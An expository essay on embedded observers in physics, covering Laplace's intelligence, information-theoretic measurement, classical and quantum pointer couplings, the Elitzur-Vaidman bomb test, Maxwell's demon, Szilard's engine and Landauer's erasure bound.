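# Embedded observers in physical models: what changes when the observer is part of the system it measures and predicts

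## The observer outside the system and the observer inside it

In physics, an observer is anything that finds out the state of something else and records it, such as a person with a notebook, a thermometer, or a camera wired to a computer. Physicists usually leave the observer out of their model of a system, much as decision theorists often model an agent as separate from its environment. This idealised external observer is not part of the system. It can learn everything in the model without affecting the system, and it calculates what will happen next. Real observers are made of the same matter as the things they observe. An embedded observer is a physical part of the system it measures or predicts, so a model that includes one must describe it by the same laws as everything else.

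### States, laws and bits

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For a system of three bits, each 0 or 1, a state is a string such as 101. A dynamical law is a rule that takes the state at one moment to the state at the next. For example, the law might move the first bit to the end at each step, so that 101 becomes 011, then 110, then 101 again. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of all positions and momenta, and the law is Newton's equations of motion.

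The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes how things go afterwards. The three-bit world is deterministic because its rule yields every later string from 101. Run backwards, the rule also yields every earlier string.

A closed system exchanges nothing with its surroundings, so its own laws alone determine how it changes. The three bits together form a closed system. The rightmost bit alone is an open system: it holds a 1 now, but its value after the next tick depends on the leftmost bit rather than on its own state. The solar system is also open. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who looks up, notices Sirius and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the light she saw had not yet entered the solar system, so the state of the solar system at that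 time could not have determined her decision.

The whole universe may be the only strictly closed system. *The Open Systems View* (Cuffaro and Hartmann, 2021) gives the physical reasons, among them that nothing shields gravity. It cites a thought experiment of Émile Borel's in which moving a few grams of matter at the distance of Sirius completely changes the microscopic state of a gas in a vessel on Earth. The usual remedy is to treat a system and its environment as one closed system. Cuffaro and Hartmann think that open systems are the fundamental ones instead. *Quantum Systems Other Than the Universe* (2024) replies that their open systems must still be autonomous, and that the impossibility of perfect isolation therefore does not support their view.

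Whoever is right about what is fundamental, the usual remedy puts the observer inside the system, because an object is open while someone measures it and the closed system that contains the object must also contain the observer. Fields (2014) argues in *Building the Observer into the System* that nobody can observe a closed system from outside, since observation requires interaction and a closed system interacts with nothing outside itself. All observers in the universe are therefore embedded in it if the universe is closed.

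Two quantities from information theory measure what an observer knows. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, define the information in an outcome of probability p as log₂(1/p), so that ruling out half of the probability gains exactly one bit. Entropy is the average of this over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

For someone who considers all eight strings of the three-bit world equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. Learning that the first bit is 1 reduces it to 2 bits. According to *Information processing in living systems* (2014), thermodynamic entropy is likewise the information one would gain by learning a system's full microscopic state.

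Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one system's state tells you, on average, about another's:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

If one bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a second bit always copies it, their mutual information is 1 bit. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, it drops to about 0.53 bits, and if the second bit is an unrelated coin toss, it is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so a thermometer reading carries as much information about a bath's temperature as the temperature carries about the reading. It therefore doesn't show which of the two is the observer.

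### Laplace's intelligence

The standard picture of the external observer comes from Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the situation of every body at one instant, and has unlimited computing power to work out the consequences. One formula would cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom, past and future. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", so every entropy it assigns is zero.

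Laplace introduced the intelligence to explain probability, which he said depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge. People with different information can therefore correctly assign different probabilities to the same event. In one of his examples, there are three urns, one filled with black balls and two with white. Someone who cannot tell the urns apart assigns a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from urn C. Someone who knows that urn A is white assigns one half, because that knowledge reduces the uncertainty about which urn holds the black balls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. The intelligence knows what all three urns contain, so it does not need probabilities.

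Laplace thought that human beings come closest to this in astronomy. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the orbit of Halley's comet and predicted that it would make its closest approach to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759, and the comet did return. This example suits the idea of an external observer because watching the comet through a telescope had no detectable effect on it, and announcing the prediction did not change its course.

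Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence, but he treated the gap as a difference of degree that better data and analysis keep narrowing. Part of the gap may instead come from the observer's position inside the world. The Encyclopedia concludes from later mathematical work that even an infinite intelligence, if embedded in the world, could not have the computing power to predict the actual future in any world remotely like ours. Determinism therefore does not imply predictability, because laws can fix everything that happens even if no observer inside the world can predict it.

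The Encyclopedia also reports a condition that the philosopher Jenann Ismael added in 2016. A full description of the world's state fixes the future only if it ends with the clause "and nothing else", because anything left out might interfere. Laplace's intelligence is left out of the state it surveys, so its forecasts hold as long as it doesn't affect anything in that state.

### Five things the external observer gets for free

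Laplace did not say how his intelligence gets its data, where it stores them or where it is located. His account depends on five unstated assumptions about this intelligence, and people using classical physics have usually made the same five assumptions about themselves.

1. It reads without touching. Classical physicists do not deny that instruments disturb things, but, as Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, point out, they typically assume that they can determine any disturbance and correct for it. An embedded observer has to interact with what it reads. The thermometer in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) absorbs heat until its mercury rises, and that heat has left the thing whose temperature it now shows.

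2. It always has a blank record and unlimited memory. A record is the feature of an observer's physical state that carries what it has learned. Inside the world a record has limited room, and it must begin in a ready state, a known starting state, which something has to supply.

3. Its own state is no part of the state it describes. Once inside, the observer is one of the things that a complete description must cover, down to the record in which it would write that description.

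4. Its predictions are not events in the world. An embedded observer's prediction is ink or sound or voltage, and other things can react to it, including the very thing it is about.

5. It needs no rule to say which part of the world it is, since it is none of them. A complete description of a world with an observer inside lists particles, instruments and brains, and marks none of them as the one that is looking. To get from the description to anything seen takes a bridge rule: a rule that says what an observer experiences, given a description of the world that contains it.

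For most of the history of physics, these simplifications were harmless. Fields notes that recording a single bit takes so little energy, compared with the energies of everyday objects, that treating the observer as detached seemed a good approximation.

A model can include the observer and still give it the privileges of an outside observer. Fields checks for this with a test that goes back to John von Neumann. The theorist must be free to move the boundary between observer and observed without changing how the world behaves. If the theory works only with the boundary in one particular place, the observer still follows special rules and in an important sense remains outside the system.

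Some physicists hold that observers can play no part in a fundamental theory, because the world existed long before human beings and will continue after them. Fields cites John Bell as the best known of these physicists. This is a strong objection to any theory that gives minds a physical power of their own. It has much less force against embedded observers as Gonda and colleagues define them, because their definition requires only a physical system, such as a thermometer, with a variable whose values can serve as a record.

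### Two descriptions of one world

When the observer is inside the system, the complete third-person description has to be kept separate from what can be read from the observer's record. The complete description gives the state of everything, including the observer and its record, and the law by which that state changes.

A two-bit system shows the difference. The left bit is the object and the right bit is the record, which starts in the ready state 0. The measurement flips the record only if the object is 1, so 10 becomes 11 and 00 stays 00. In the third-person description, the final state might be 11. The observer inside the system has only the record, 1, and to conclude that the object is 1 must also know how the measurement works and that the record began at 0. If the observer doesn't know the starting value, and 0 and 1 were equally likely, a record of 1 fits an object at 0 just as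 well, and the mutual information between object and record falls from one bit to zero.

Gonda and colleagues call this extra knowledge non-empirical and treat it as background that the record need not contain. This keeps their model simple, but it also retains part of the outside observer's standpoint, since a real observer would have to store that knowledge in its own body.

Observers inside and outside a system can differ even about time. Svozil (2009), in *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, sets up a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by a fixed local rule, in which signals travel one cell per tick. An outside observer sees a single time for the whole row and can tell which objects are at rest. Observers made of cells have only signals and clocks. They adopt Einstein's convention, which counts two clocks as synchronized if, by their readings, a signal takes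 as long to go out as to come back. For a pair of clocks moving along the row at a third of signal speed, one signal in Svozil's example takes three ticks out and one tick back, so the observers reset one clock by a tick to make both readings two. The clocks are then synchronized under the convention, but not in the automaton's own time. The coordinates that such observers build obey the Lorentz transformations, the formulas of special relativity, even though the automaton has an absolute time. Svozil acknowledges that much of this result comes from the convention, which makes the signal speed the same for everyone by definition.

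The third-person description exists in models like these because the modeller begins by writing it down. Gonda and colleagues keep it in principle, even where no observer inside the model could ever have it. Stronger forms of perspectivalism make every fact relative to some perspective. Classical mechanics gives little reason to go that far, but the question is open in quantum theory, where what the underlying state is depends on the interpretation.

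### Who raised the question

The idea has no clear starting date, but Svozil's *Computational universes* traces it back to Roger Boscovich, who remarked around 1755 that if the whole universe shrank or turned, and we with it, we would notice nothing. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper published two papers that applied paradoxes of self-reference to physics, including the problem of a machine that has to predict itself. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* describes these papers as almost forgotten. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and organisms, also took up the question. Its second-order version, which Heinz von Foerster championed in talks such as *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), includes the observer in the feedback loop. The Cybernetics Society lists "Am I a part of, or apart from, the Universe?" among the questions that are undecidable in principle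 in von Foerster's scheme. Von Foerster saw the choice of answer as partly ethical. As Pangaro explains in *Invitation to Recursioning*, people who count themselves a part of the universe admit that they change it when they change themselves. Physicists who study embedded observers assume that the observer is part of the universe and work out what follows.

Otto Rössler called the physics of an observer inside the system endophysics, meaning physics from within. Its opposite is exophysics. *Contextual completeness and a classification scheme for theories* (2015) gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, whose absolute observer stands outside space and time. Svozil independently drew much the same distinction, between intrinsic observers and an extrinsic, "God's eye" view that changes nothing. Rössler focused mostly on the interface between observer and object, while Svozil worked through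 small automata in which one can check every step. Svozil was almost shocked by how similar their ideas were when invited to a conference on endophysics in Linz in 1992, and later learned that embedded observers had long seemed nearly self-evident to people trained in systems science, such as the mathematician John Casti.

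## Why measuring requires an interaction

An embedded observer can measure an object only by interacting with it. The object and the observer's record start out uncorrelated, they interact, and afterwards the state of the record depends on the state of the object. In their model, Gonda and colleagues assume without proof that empirical information about an object is a correlation between the object and a record, and that physical interactions create this correlation. This assumption needs testing, first on simple cases and then on cases that seem to violate it.

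### Measuring one bit

The two-bit measurement from the previous section, with object b and record r, follows the law

(b, r) → (b, r XOR b)

The XOR of two bits is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, so the record flips only when the object is 1. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Object, record before | Object, record after | Probability if r starts at 0 | Probability if r is random |
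|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

If the record starts at 0, the object and record together have one bit of entropy before the measurement, all of it in the object. Afterwards the only possible states are 00 and 11. Each bit then has an entropy of 1 bit and their joint entropy is still 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the record starts in a random state, all four joint states are equally likely before and after. The joint entropy is 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The interaction is the same in both cases, so an interaction alone is not enough for a measurement.

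In an intermediate case, where the record starts at 1 one time in ten, its initial entropy is 0.47 bits and the measurement yields 0.53 bits. The mutual information in this example always equals the record's final entropy minus its initial entropy. A one-bit record can't end with more than one bit of entropy, so uncertainty about its initial state reduces the information it can carry about the object by the same amount.

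### Why a reversible law needs a ready state

No reversible law can correlate a record with an object if all their joint states start out equally likely. A reversible law never takes two different states to the same state, because then it could not be run backwards. If the object has n possible states and the record has m, the law can only shuffle the nm joint states. They are still equally likely after the shuffle, so the record carries no information about the object. For two bits, this is true of all 24 reversible laws.

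A perfect correlation between two bits means that the states 01 and 10 never occur. A law that shuffles the four states can't rule out two of them if all four are possible at the start. When the record starts at 0, only two states are possible, and the law just has to move them to 00 and 11.

Gonda and colleagues prove this for a model of classical particles and point out that it holds in any theory with reversible dynamics. It can fail under an irreversible law such as (b, r) → (b, b), which overwrites the record r with the object's value b, whatever the record held before. But if the underlying physics is reversible, the old value of r must be stored somewhere, for example in a third bit, and that bit must start in a ready state.

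The argument applies only to the object's state after the interaction. In a swap, (b, r) → (r, b), the record ends up with the object's old value, even if r was completely random. But the object now has the record's old random value, so the observer doesn't know the object's current state. A second observer who swaps with the object immediately afterwards gets a result unrelated to the first. An observer can therefore learn about the object's past state without a ready state, but needs one to learn about its present state.

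### The same measurement in classical mechanics

Modeling measurement with bits understates how much it disturbs the object. The XOR law changes the record but leaves the object's value alone. In classical mechanics, an object that influences the record is also influenced by it.

Let the object have position q and momentum p, and let the measuring device be a pointer with position Q and momentum P. A Hamiltonian is an expression for the energy from which the motion follows: each position changes at a rate equal to the derivative of H with respect to its momentum, and each momentum at minus the derivative with respect to its position. Let the interaction be

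H = g q P

where g is the strength of the coupling. Then Q changes at the rate gq, p changes at the rate −gP, and q and P stay constant. If the interaction lasts a time τ, short enough for all other motion to be negligible, the result is

Q → Q + gτq

p → p − gτP

The pointer moves in proportion to the object's position, which is the measurement. The object's momentum also changes, in proportion to the pointer's momentum.

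Suppose gτ = 1, the object has q = 3 and p = 5, and the pointer has Q = 0 and P = 2. After the interaction the pointer is at 3, the correct position, and the object's momentum has dropped from 5 to 3. If the pointer's momentum had been −2, the pointer would still end at 3, but the object's momentum would have risen to 7. The observer therefore can't tell from the reading how much the object's momentum changed. The observer also needs to know the starting value of Q. If the pointer began at 1, it would end at 4, and an observer who thought it began at 0 would conclude that the object was at 4 instead of 3.

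The kick doesn't change q, so it does no harm if the observer only wants to know where the object is at that moment. But it changes where the object will be later. If the object has a mass of 1 and the kick is −2, then after ten units of time the object is 20 units from where it would otherwise have been.

### When the observer can correct for the kick

An observer who knows P can undo the disturbance by adding gτP back to the object's momentum or, better, can use a pointer with almost no momentum. This is the standard argument that classical measurement need not disturb anything. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) applies it to the coupling above and concludes that any property of a classical system can be measured to any accuracy without disturbance, because the pointer's initial momentum can be arbitrarily small. *A stochastic model for quantum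 measurement* (2013) uses the same kind of coupling and adds that accuracy is limited only by how well one can read the pointer's position. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, makes a similar point with two coupled pendulums. If the object is very heavy and the measuring device very light, the disturbance becomes negligible for practical purposes.

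All of this is correct for an observer who can choose the pointer's momentum. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, ask how an embedded observer could choose it. In their model, the observer's record is the position of its pointer, so it can't directly access the pointer's momentum. It could measure that momentum with a second pointer, but doing so shifts the first pointer's position by an amount that depends on the second pointer's unknown momentum, so the first pointer's starting position is no longer known. Using a third pointer to measure the second one's momentum raises the same problem, and adding more pointers never yields a reliable value.

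The same difficulty affects an observer who tries to measure position and momentum together. *Observability and Predictability* proposes to do this with two pointers and the coupling H = g q P₁ + h p P₂. If gτ and hτ are both 1, the first pointer moves by q + P₂/2 and the second by p − P₁/2, so each pointer's unknown momentum adds an unknown error to the other's reading. The method works if both momenta are zero, which the observer would again have to know or arrange.

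The two sides therefore agree on the equations but disagree about what an observer may have at the start. The regress also depends on the observer reading only positions. Fankhauser and colleagues acknowledge that an observer with direct access to its own complete state could escape the limit they derive.

Real pointers are never perfectly still, because they have a temperature. Theurel (2021), in *Measurement, information, and disturbance in Hamiltonian mechanics*, works out what follows. The model avoids the regress by preparing the pointer without measuring it. The pointer sits in a trap, something like a bowl with the ready position at the bottom, and cools until it has nearly settled there. Some thermal jitter remains in both its position and its momentum. The jitter in position limits the precision of the measurement, and the jitter in momentum makes the kick uncertain. Their product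 is

precision × disturbance = kT/Ω

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and Ω is the frequency at which the pointer oscillates in its trap. A stronger coupling does not change this product. Making g ten times larger makes the reading ten times sharper and the kick ten times more uncertain. A lighter pointer doesn't help either if its trap has the same frequency, since it jitters less in momentum but more in position.

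For a pointer at room temperature with a frequency of a million radians per second, kT/Ω is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ joule-seconds, roughly 80 million times the corresponding quantum limit, ħ/2. Cooling the pointer to a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero reduces the ratio to about 260, if the classical formula still holds there. The classical limit has no fixed minimum, unlike the quantum one, because one can always cool the pointer further or tighten the trap. Theurel connects the classical limit to the third law of thermodynamics, which rules out reaching absolute zero in a finite number of steps. Theurel found no design that beats this limit but did not prove that none exists.

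### The quantum version

John von Neumann described quantum measurement with essentially the same coupling. If the object has a definite position q, the pointer moves by gτq, as before. If the object is in a superposition of positions, the interaction pairs each position with its own pointer reading. For bits, an object in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and a record in the state |0⟩ become

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

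This is an entangled state, so neither bit has a complete quantum state of its own. The interaction has correlated the bits without selecting a result. The measurement problem is the question of what happens next, and it becomes acute when the record belongs to an observer such as Wigner's friend.

In quantum mechanics, the kick from a measurement also becomes unavoidable. A quantum pointer cannot have both a precise position and a precise momentum, so cooling it cannot reduce the product of the two uncertainties below ħ/2. Svozil attributes this limit to the exchange of at least one quantum of action, which is why the light pendulum trick no longer works.

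### Knowledge without contact

There are several ways to learn about something without touching it, and each one puts pressure on the claim that knowledge requires interaction.

A common cause can correlate two systems that have never interacted. If a random bit c is copied first into a blank bit b and then into a blank bit r, b and r share one bit of mutual information. Similarly, someone who packs one glove of a pair and finds that it is the left one knows that the right one is at home. *Quantum Mechanical Interaction-Free Measurements* (Elitzur and Vaidman, 1993) gives a quantum example in which two objects start a fixed distance apart, so measuring the position of one reveals the position of the other. The observer therefore need not interact with the object itself, but the correlation still comes from earlier interactions with a shared source, and the observer needs to know about them.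 The copying also used up two blank bits, as the counting argument requires.

An observer can also know an object's state by preparing it, which still requires an interaction. If r is known to be 0 and the observer swaps its value with the object's, the object is now 0. The observer knows this without having any record correlated with the object's present state, since a bit that is certain to be 0 has no entropy and so no mutual information with anything. Gonda and colleagues count this too as non-empirical knowledge.

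Null results are harder to explain. Suppose an object is in one of two boxes. Someone finds the first box empty and concludes that the object is in the second, which nobody has touched. The bit example also contains a null result. When the object is 0, the XOR law changes neither bit, but the observer still learns that the object is 0, because the record would have flipped if the object had been 1. "Interaction" therefore has to mean a coupling in the law, which covers all possible cases, and not an event that happens in every measurement.

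In quantum mechanics, even a null result can change the object. Vaidman, in *The Meaning of the Interaction-Free Measurements*, discusses two examples. In Renninger's, a photon spreads out as a spherical wave, and a detector covers part of the sphere. If the wave passes the detector without being detected, the photon's wave function loses the part that would have hit the detector. In Dicke's, light shines on one part of a well that holds an atom, and no light scatters. The atom's state now excludes the illuminated part, and its average energy is higher than before. In the full analysis, this increase doesn't violate energy conservation, because a short light pulse has a large uncertainty in energy.

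### The bomb test

Elitzur and Vaidman asked whether someone could find an object by a null result of this kind without knowing anything about it beforehand. Their example is a stock of bombs built to explode when a single photon hits the sensor. Some are duds, and photons pass through their sensors unaffected. The task is to find a live bomb without exploding it. This is impossible in classical physics, because the only way to test a sensor is to send light to it.

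Their solution uses an interferometer. A half-silvered mirror splits a photon's path into two routes, which meet again at a second half-silvered mirror with a detector on each side. The experimenter adjusts the routes so that, when both are open, the two contributions to the wave heading for detector D2 cancel and every photon goes to detector D1. The sensor sits in one route.

With a dud, both routes are open and D2 never clicks. A live bomb blocks one route, so there is nothing left to cancel the other contribution. There are three possible outcomes with a live bomb:

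- The photon hits the sensor and the bomb explodes, with probability 1/2.
- D1 clicks, with probability 1/4. A dud would give the same result, so the experimenter learns nothing and can try again.
- D2 clicks, with probability 1/4. The bomb must be live, and it has not exploded.

If the experimenter repeats the test whenever D1 clicks, the chance of finding a live bomb intact is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which adds up to 1/3. Mirrors that send only a small part of the wave towards the bomb raise this to almost 1/2.

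*Upper bounds on quantum query complexity inspired by the Elitzur-Vaidman bomb tester* (2014) describes a later version of the bomb test that can make the chance of an explosion as small as one likes. It uses the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement keeps a system from changing. At each step, the photon's state turns a little towards the bomb's route. If the bomb is a dud, these small turns add up until the photon has moved over completely. A live bomb, if it does not explode, resets the photon at every step. With a hundred steps, the chance of an explosion is about 2.4 percent.

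*Atomic "bomb testing"* (2016) reports a test of this kind with single atoms. The results violated the Leggett–Garg inequality, which holds if objects always have definite states and an observer can read those states without disturbing them.

The test may not really be free of interaction. The usual argument that it is free of interaction is that there was only one photon, and if it had hit the bomb, it could not have reached D2. Elitzur and Vaidman say that this argument depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, all three outcomes happen, and the observer who finds the bomb intact has a counterpart in another branch who sees it explode. Vaidman later added that a bomb that explodes at every interaction cannot exist. In quantum theory, scattering that changes an object's internal state always comes with some scattering that leaves it unchanged,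 so some photons must bounce off the bomb without setting it off. Vaidman therefore defines the method as a way to find bombs of any sensitivity, at least sometimes, without exploding them.

The test can also change the object's state. Suppose the bomb is replaced by a particle that scatters photons and is in an equal superposition of being inside the interferometer and being somewhere else. D2 then clicks with probability 1/8, and when it does, the particle's state changes from the superposition to being definitely inside, even though no photon scattered from it.

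*Quantum Measurements* (2014) holds that every measurement begins with an interaction, and accepts the term "interaction-free" only in the sense that a working bomb would have exploded if a photon had reached it. This seems right, because if the laws did not couple photons to sensors, live bombs and duds would behave identically and detector D2 would never click. The bomb test shows that an observer can learn something about an object without anything passing between them. This is compatible with the weaker claim that the laws must connect the two, either directly or through a common cause.

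### Does measurement require an open system?

In *The Measurement Problem Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, Cuffaro (2023) quotes a March 1928 letter in which Niels Bohr told Paul Dirac that the contrast between observation and the classical idea of isolated objects is decisive for the limits of classical concepts in quantum theory. Whether it follows that measurement requires an open system depends on which system is meant.

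The object must be open during the measurement, though it can be closed before and after. In the pointer example, its momentum changes by −gτP, which its own state does not determine. With classical bits, the object is open only in a weaker sense, because the law connects it to the record but b keeps its value.

The object and observer can together form a closed system. The two bits do, and their joint entropy stays at 1 bit while their mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The object and pointer also form a closed system during the interaction, with a constant energy of gqP. Over the whole measurement, however, the pointer model is not completely closed, because someone has to switch the coupling on and off. In a completely closed system, the parts have to do this themselves. For example, the pointer could fly past the object and be near enough to respond to it only briefly.

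Bohr's letter also says that permanent results are inherent in the idea of observation, but a closed reversible system does not guarantee permanence. If the XOR law acts a second time, 11 goes back to 10 and the record is blank again. If records had to be strictly permanent, the two bits would not perform a measurement. That requirement seems too strict, because a record only has to last as long as the observer uses it. In a large closed system, a record can last very long because undoing it would mean reversing its effects on everything else.

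### Are open or closed systems fundamental?

Cuffaro and Hartmann take open systems to be fundamental. They argue that physicists should put an environment's influence directly into the equation for the system itself, rather than enclose the object and observer in one closed system. In quantum theory, this means describing the system by a density operator, which gives probabilities for measurement results even when the system is entangled with something else. It also means allowing non-unitary changes as well as the reversible, unitary changes that closed quantum systems undergo.

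One of their arguments is that no device prepares a system perfectly, so the accurate description of the system's state is always a density operator with a small error term. Physicists arrive at the pure state of an ideal closed system by ignoring that error. They also note that biology and much of social science treat their systems as open, without having to derive the behaviour from a larger closed system. Their view allows the universe to be closed but does not require it. If the universe as a whole changed in a non-unitary way, they think neither "open" nor "closed" would describe it properly, because there would be nothing outside for it to interact with.

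David Wallace, in *Quantum Systems Other Than the Universe*, agrees that physics is not only about isolated systems. He takes its proper subject to be autonomous systems. A system is autonomous if its own present and past determine its future, or at least the probabilities of its possible futures, without the details of its environment. A pollen grain in water is autonomous because its jittering depends on the water's temperature and not on what each molecule does. If three stars of similar mass orbit one another, any two of them do not form an autonomous system, because predicting their motion requires tracking the third.

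But Wallace thinks closed systems still have a special role in explaining open ones. To shield a quantum computer from its surroundings, engineers need to know how the surroundings affect it, which requires a model of both. The open systems view also has a consistency problem. Two open systems together make up a larger system with its own law, and the law for each part follows from the law for the whole, which is the kind of derivation the view was supposed to replace. Wallace's final argument is that physicists have successfully explained superconductivity, the decay of excited atoms and much else by starting from larger closed systems.

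Wallace concedes that the arrow of time is a partial exception. Nobody can derive irreversible behaviour from reversible laws without an extra assumption about the initial state. A defender of open systems can say that slight outside disturbances destroy the delicate correlations that would otherwise let a process run backwards. Most specialists reply that this still leaves unexplained why the disturbances all favour the same direction of time.

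There is a strong case for modelling a measured object and the record of its measurement together, as Theurel's classical model shows. If a series of pointers measures an object continuously and nobody reads them, the object's probability distribution spreads out and its entropy rises. The equation for this also describes an object in contact with a heat bath. It is a valid law for an open system, but it leaves out the pointer readings, which are needed to describe what an observer has learned. Including them requires a joint model of object and record, but the modelled system need not be perfectly closed or include the whole universe.

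### A fresh record for each measurement

An observer that keeps measuring needs a supply of blank records. Suppose its record already holds one random bit, b₁, and then interacts with a second, b₂. The record ends up holding b₁ XOR b₂, which shows whether the two bits are the same but carries no information about either one alone. To learn both bits, the observer needs a second blank record, or it has to copy the first result elsewhere and blank the old record, which also requires a blank record to copy into. A closed world can contain many blank records, but the counting argument also limits how an observer can get more of them, because no reversible law can turn a collection of completely random bits into zeros.

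## What a measurement uses up

Reversible laws cannot erase old records by themselves, so an observer that keeps measuring has to move the randomness in those records somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. Physicists worked out how much heat this releases while trying to explain why an imaginary observer could not break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system does not decrease on average.

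### Maxwell's demon

James Clerk Maxwell described this observer in an 1867 letter that Kastner (2026) quotes at length in *Maxwell's Demon*. Two vessels, A and B, hold gas at the same temperature, and a wall with a small hole separates them. A tiny being watches the molecules and opens and closes the hole with a weightless slide. It lets a molecule pass from A to B only if the molecule is slower than the average in B, and from B to A only if it is faster than the average in A. The being alternates between the two directions, so the number of molecules in each vessel stays the same while A gets hotter and B gets colder. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, although the being has done no work.

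Maxwell's being, which later writers named the demon, knows the molecules' velocities "by simple inspection". It therefore has two of the outside observer's privileges: it can measure the molecules without interacting with them, and it never runs out of blank memory.

### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule and one bit. The molecule moves in a box of volume V, whose walls stay at temperature T.

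1. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box.
2. It looks to see which half the molecule is in and records "left" or "right".
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by hitting the partition, pushes it towards the empty half and lifts the weight. The walls supply heat to replace the energy that the molecule loses.
4. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the demon takes it out, and the molecule again has the whole box to itself.

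A gas of one molecule in a volume v has the pressure kT/v. Adding up the work as the volume grows from V/2 to V gives

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

The box is now back in its original condition, and heat from the walls has turned entirely into work. If the demon could repeat this forever, it would break the second law.

But the demon has changed. Its record was blank and now holds "left" or "right". Just after step 2, the record and the molecule shared one bit of mutual information. By the end, the record still holds a random bit, but the two share no information because the molecule could be anywhere.

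### Landauer's bound and Bennett's answer

Rolf Landauer worked out the cost of clearing such a bit in 1961. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a thermodynamic entropy of k ln 2, and a bit that is certainly 0 has none. If the underlying laws are reversible, resetting the bit must raise the entropy of something else by at least k ln 2. If that entropy goes into surroundings at temperature T, they receive at least

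Q = kT ln 2

of heat. At 300 K this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so erasing a terabyte of random data would take at least 23 billionths of a joule.

Before Landauer's bound was well understood, Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor argued that the demon must dissipate energy when it measures, because seeing a molecule takes at least one photon with enough energy to stand out from the background thermal radiation. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, argues that measurement has no unavoidable dissipation. Copying a value into a blank record is reversible, as with the XOR law, so a slow enough mechanism can do it with arbitrarily little dissipation. Resetting the record for the next cycle dissipates at least kT ln 2, which cancels the work gained. According to Bennett, most of Szilard's paper seems to attribute the entropy increase to the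 measurement, but the detailed mathematics at the end places it in the resetting step.

Clearing a record takes no work if the object still has the value the record shows, because the observer can undo the measurement. Szilard's demon can't do this after step 4, because extracting the work destroyed the correlation it would need.

### How measuring and erasing share the cost

Bennett's answer holds for a symmetric memory, whose states 0 and 1 have the same free energy (the part of its energy that is available to do work). Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, derived bounds for memories in general. Let H be the entropy of the measurement results, I the mutual information between object and record, both in bits, and ΔF the average rise in the memory's free energy when it goes from its ready state to holding a result. Then

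W(measuring) ≥ ΔF − kT ln 2 × (H − I)

W(erasing) ≥ kT ln 2 × H − ΔF

W(measuring) + W(erasing) ≥ kT ln 2 × I

If one measures information in natural units, where a bit counts as ln 2, the last bound is simply kT times the information gained.

Sagawa and Ueda give an example in which erasing requires no net work. The memory is a box with one molecule in it and a partition that leaves four fifths of the volume on the left, for "0", and one fifth on the right, for "1". Both results are equally likely. To erase, the observer moves the partition to the middle, which yields 0.22 kT of work on average. It then removes the partition and compresses the molecule into the left four fifths, which takes the same 0.22 kT. But writing a "1" requires 1.39 kT of work to compress the molecule from the large compartment into the small one. This happens half the time, so measuring takes 0.69 kT on average,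 which is kT ln 2. The designer of a memory can therefore choose which step requires the work but cannot reduce the total.

The total work depends on how much the observer learns. A symmetric record that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits about the object, so using and clearing it takes at least 0.37 kT of work. Sagawa and Ueda had also shown that a demon with I bits of mutual information can extract at most kT ln 2 × I more work than the ordinary second law allows, so the extra work is at most what the demon needs to use and clear its record.

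### Objections to Landauer's principle

John Earman and John Norton proposed a demon that never seems to erase anything. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The "right" program ends by changing the memory from R to L, which is reversible because within that program the memory is known to be R. The "left" program leaves the memory at L. Both programs then return to the same starting point. Bennett replies that this return is the irreversible step, since two different states of the machine lead to the same next state. In a mechanical version, the barrier between two possible positions of a part disappears at some point. The part then has twice as much room, like a gas expanding into a vacuum, and pushing it back takes work.

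Earman and Norton also raise a dilemma. If the demon obeys the second law, Landauer's principle isn't needed to defeat it, and if it doesn't, the principle can't be relied on either. Bennett concedes that this objection has some merit and defends the principle mainly as a way to teach where the demon has to give off entropy. The dilemma is less serious than it looks for an embedded observer, because the need to move entropy elsewhere follows from reversible laws and a count of states, which apply to the demon as they do to everything else. Converting that entropy into a definite amount of heat requires the further assumption that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium.

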